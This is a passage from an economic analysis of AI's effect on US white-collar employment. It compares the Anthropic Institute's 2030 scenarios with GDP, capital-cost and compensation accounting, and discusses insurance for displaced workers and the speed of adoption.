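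Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) describes a report with a much larger figure. The report, by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. It attributes the gap to a lack of hiring, not to layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause. The gap also includes the effects of anything else that slowed hiring, such as higher interest rates.

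Multiplying 1.5 million by $145,000 gives about $218 billion, which would cancel the annual surplus of $183 billion, as would any price above $122,000. But those prices are based on people who lost long-held jobs, not on graduates whom an insurer never hired. The 1.5 million gap also built up over several years, while the surplus is annual.

As a rough estimate, suppose each of the 1.5 million people never hired spends six more months looking for a $50,000 job, with free time worth half the pay, and then earns $3,000 a year less for ten years. Each loses $12,500 from the wait and about $23,000 in present value from the lower pay, for a one-time loss of about $53 billion across the group. That is more than twice the highest estimate of the yearly cost of the announced layoffs, so these people add a good deal to the total even though the layoff estimates don't apply to them. They also get less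 help because, as Equitable Growth points out, unemployment insurance excludes almost all entry-level workers, including young graduates.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Companies' gains do appear in GDP. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, simulates the US economy month by month to 2030. It presents scenarios of modest, substantial and extreme change, without attaching probabilities to them.

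The model sorts workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office work, employ 62 percent of workers, and AI affects only their tasks. Everybody else, from electricians to home carers, feels AI indirectly. The gain in productivity is approximately

labour's share of income × share of tasks AI can help with × share of that work where people use it × saving on each task

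In the substantial case, this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. The saving is measured in logarithms, so 0.45 means the cost of a task falls by 36 percent.

Displacement depends on whether AI automates tasks or assists workers. When it automates a task, the whole wage for that task goes to the owners of capital, however small the saving. Employers then want fewer cognitive workers. Each year, these workers' pay moves only halfway to the level that would keep them all employed, so employers leave vacancies unfilled and lay off the remaining surplus. The people laid off must mostly look for work outside cognitive occupations. In normal times, a month of their searching is 17 percent as effective as a month of searching by someone already working there. In the extreme case, it is 4 percent.

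| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6 percent | +8.3 percent | +32.4 percent |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5 percent | −3.9 percent | −21.5 percent |
| Unemployment rate (3.8 percent without AI) | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | +0.4 percent | −0.3 percent | −11.5 percent |
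| Other workers' wage, compared with no AI | +1.1 percent | +5.9 percent | +33.6 percent |
| Income of capital owners, compared with no AI | +3.1 percent | +18.9 percent | +81.4 percent |

In the extreme case, total pay is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, so capital owners receive nearly all of the increase in GDP. Office workers lose about as much in pay as other workers gain.

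Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults and ran their answers through the model. The median respondent's expectations lead to GDP 8.6 percent higher, close to the substantial case. For the middle half of respondents, the increase ranges from 3 to 19 percent.

The model leaves out lasting pay cuts, because displaced workers who find a job in the other group immediately earn its full wage. It also leaves out the layoff trap.

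### Why lost jobs should not come off the GDP figure

Korinek and colleagues calculate GDP from the number of people who have jobs. In the extreme case, unemployment is 8.1 percentage points higher than without AI, or about 14 million people in a labour force of 170 million. The gain of 32.4 percent already excludes what those people would have produced.

A variant of the extreme case gives an idea of how much that is. If cognitive pay adjusts at once, it falls by 42 percent, but unemployment is only 3.1 percent and GDP is 36.6 percent above the no-AI path. In the main version, where pay adjusts more slowly, GDP is lower by 4.2 percent of its no-AI level. That level would be about $33 trillion in 2030, in 2024 dollars, so the slower adjustment costs about $1.4 trillion a year. An analyst who then deducted a year's pay for the 14 million unemployed, or $700 billion at $50,000 each, would be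 counting the same idle time twice.

Deducting the figures from layoff studies would be worse, because those figures also include pay cuts, and part of a pay cut is a transfer that stays in GDP as profit.

Some corrections are legitimate because GDP omits the items altogether:

- **Free time.** If the 14 million value their time at half of a $50,000 salary, the analyst should add back about $350 billion a year.
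- **Lost skill.** Cognitive employment falls by about 22 million in the extreme case. If every one of those people ended up producing $8,000 a year less than the model assumes, GDP would be $175 billion lower, less than 2 percent of the $10.7 trillion gain.
- **Illness and early death.** Masur and Posner's external costs, at $232,000 a person in current prices, would come to $5.1 trillion for the 22 million. The bill is large, but it comes once, and the gain comes every year.
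- **Chatbots at home.** The model puts no value on household use of AI. The $183 billion surplus would add about 0.6 percent of GDP, though nearly half of the people surveyed in March also used the tools for work, so part of their surplus may already be in GDP.

Whether deducting lost output counts the loss twice depends on the forecast. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, describe four scenarios for the next 30 years. The number of workers falls by 2 percent in one scenario and by 6 percent in another. They assume neither loss lowers GDP, because the remaining workers work more or better in one case and extra investment fills the gap in the other. An analyst who doubts this can fairly subtract the missing output once. If labour earns 60 percent of income, losing 6 percent of workers would lower GDP by about 3.6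 percent.

### What the extra machines cost

GDP counts the extra data centres and machines as output, as it does in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model of automation since 1980, whereas the counting rule deducts their cost. This is a much bigger defect in GDP as a measure of benefit than its treatment of jobs.

In the extreme case, the country has 56.3 percent more capital than it would have had without AI. People have to save to pay for that capital, and it wears out. Capital earned 40 percent of income before AI, so at that rate of return the extra capital costs 0.4 × 56.3, or 22.5 percent of no-AI GDP. Subtracting this cost reduces the gain from 32.4 to 9.9 percent. That is probably still too high, because savers in the model demand a higher return for supplying more capital, and computer chips wear out faster than the 5 percent a year the model uses for all capital.

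The next table includes that deduction for each scenario, along with the cost of fully compensating cognitive workers. The compensation is a transfer, so the only cost counted is the activity that the extra taxes discourage, again at 40 cents per dollar.

| Percent of no-AI GDP in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Substantial, with "so-so" AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in GDP | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 | 7.2 |
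| Cost of the extra capital | 0.9 | 5.5 | 22.5 | 5.4 |
| Gain to society | 0.7 | 2.8 | 9.9 | 1.8 |
| Compensation needed | 0.1 | 1.7 | 11.6 | 6.0 |
| Activity lost in raising it | Under 0.1 | 0.7 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| Gain if the losers are paid | 0.6 | 2.1 | 5.3 | −0.6 |

The last column is a variant that Korinek and colleagues mention in a footnote. AI is as capable and as widely used as in the substantial case, but it automates nine-tenths of the work it affects, creates no new tasks for people, and needs scarce capital. GDP rises by 7.2 percent, while total pay falls by 4.3 percent of GDP. Keeping cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level would take 84 percent of the gain. The paper gives no figure for capital in this variant, but owners' income must rise by 11.5 percent of GDP (7.2 + 4.3), which implies about 13.5 percent more capital.

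This variant passes the potential compensation test because society gains 1.8 percent of GDP, but it narrowly fails if the government actually pays the compensation. It would pass even with compensation paid if taxes wasted less than 30 cents on the dollar instead of 40. In the extreme case, the country would still gain if taxes wasted up to 85 cents.

### Income weights in the scenarios

Income weights can favour AI in the extreme case, where cognitive workers lose pay equal to 11.6 percent of GDP and other workers gain nearly as much. If the losing households have incomes of $75,000 and the gaining ones $50,000, the 2023 US formula counts the loss as 11.6 and the gain as about 20, before including any gain to the owners of capital. If the incomes are reversed, the loss counts as 20 and the workers' gain as under 12. The owners also gain about 10, but this is weighted at a quarter for households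 on $200,000, which is too little to make up the difference.

Cognitive workers are better paid on average, so the favourable version seems closer to the truth. But it treats the loss as equally shared, when nearly one in five of these workers is out of work and larger losses should get higher weights.

The weighted result is less favorable to AI when only the rich gain. In the most severe scenario that Dynan and colleagues consider, productivity grows by an extra percentage point a year, 6 percent fewer people work, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the top fifth. Half that boost to productivity raises GDP by 16 percent over 30 years, so a full point might raise it by about 32 percent. The owners would then gain about 36 percent of GDP, including the pay of the workers they no longer need, and the displaced workers would lose 3.6 percent. The gain is about ten times the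 loss before weighting, but with weights for households on $200,000 and $50,000, the gain becomes 8.9 and the loss 6.3. If the workers' households started on $37,500, the weighted loss would exceed the weighted gain.

### The choice that matters most

Of the accounting choices, how to measure the benefit matters most. In the substantial case, deducting the cost of capital removes about $1.8 trillion a year. Masur and Posner's external costs, the highest price anyone has proposed for what GDP leaves out, would remove a one-time $0.9 trillion for the 4 million cognitive jobs lost. The deduction for capital is also larger than the external costs in the other two main scenarios. After that deduction, the yearly gain in each scenario would cover the external costs in under two years.

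The choice of forecast matters more than the choice of accounting rule. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* puts several forecasts into nearly the same formula. The annual productivity gain is 0.07 percentage points with Acemoglu's assumptions, 0.68 with those of the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, and 2.10 in the Anthropic Institute's extreme case. The largest gain is thirty times the smallest, while the nonzero unweighted prices for a lost $50,000 job differ by a factor of seven.

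The cost assigned to each displaced job changes whether benefits exceed costs only when the analysis counts a narrow benefit, such as the chatbot surplus, or when the AI is barely cheaper than the people it replaces. Many decisions involve AI that is barely cheaper, and the national total does not help with those.

### What it would cost to insure the losers

Litan's Brookings proposal, *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, would protect workers from the disruption AI causes in the labour market. Whether the insurance is affordable depends on how many people need it. At the present rate of 59,000 announced layoffs a year, fully compensating workers for losses of $53,000 each would cost about $3 billion a year. Raising that in taxes would discourage a little over $1 billion of economic activity, which is trivial compared with the surplus from chatbots. In the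 Anthropic Institute's extreme case, full compensation would cost $3.8 trillion a year, which Korinek and colleagues compare to Social Security and Medicare combined.

Insurance that pays only after a layoff also misses people who were never hired. If most of AI's effect continues to come through reduced hiring, a plan could be generous and cheap and still reach few of the people who lose out.

### A good technology can arrive too fast

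All three scenarios pass the compensation test, but this doesn't show that faster adoption of AI is better, because the scenarios differ in much more than speed. In the extreme case, AI can do more kinds of work, saves more on each task and creates no new tasks for people. Testing the effect of speed requires holding the end point fixed, as Levy Yeyati did, and in that model the faster path is worthwhile only if AI raises output per worker by at least 7.2 percent. The productivity gain is 13.4 percent in the extreme case, which is above that threshold, and 3.1 percent in the substantial case, which is below it. However, the substantial case also involves much less automation, which lowers the threshold by an amount nobody has calculated.

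Only the benefits that a delay would postpone count in favour of speed. If a tax or a severance rule led insurers to put off automating their claims departments for two years, people would still use chatbots at home and the $183 billion surplus would not change. An analyst who weighs that whole surplus against the cost of faster layoffs makes the same mistake as one who justifies driverless trucks by the lives that driverless cars would save.

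Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) gives the best argument for rapid adoption, that it could bring much faster growth and with it the tax revenue to support the people it hurts. Dynan and colleagues' budget estimates are a reason for caution. An extra half a percentage point of productivity growth a year would leave federal debt lower by 39 percent of GDP after 30 years, but 30 of those 39 points come from letting spending fall behind incomes. If Congress kept spending in line with GDP, as it mostly has, much of the improvement would disappear. The revenue would also arrive slowly, with GDP only about 5 percent higher after the first decade, while displaced workers need support in the first year or two.
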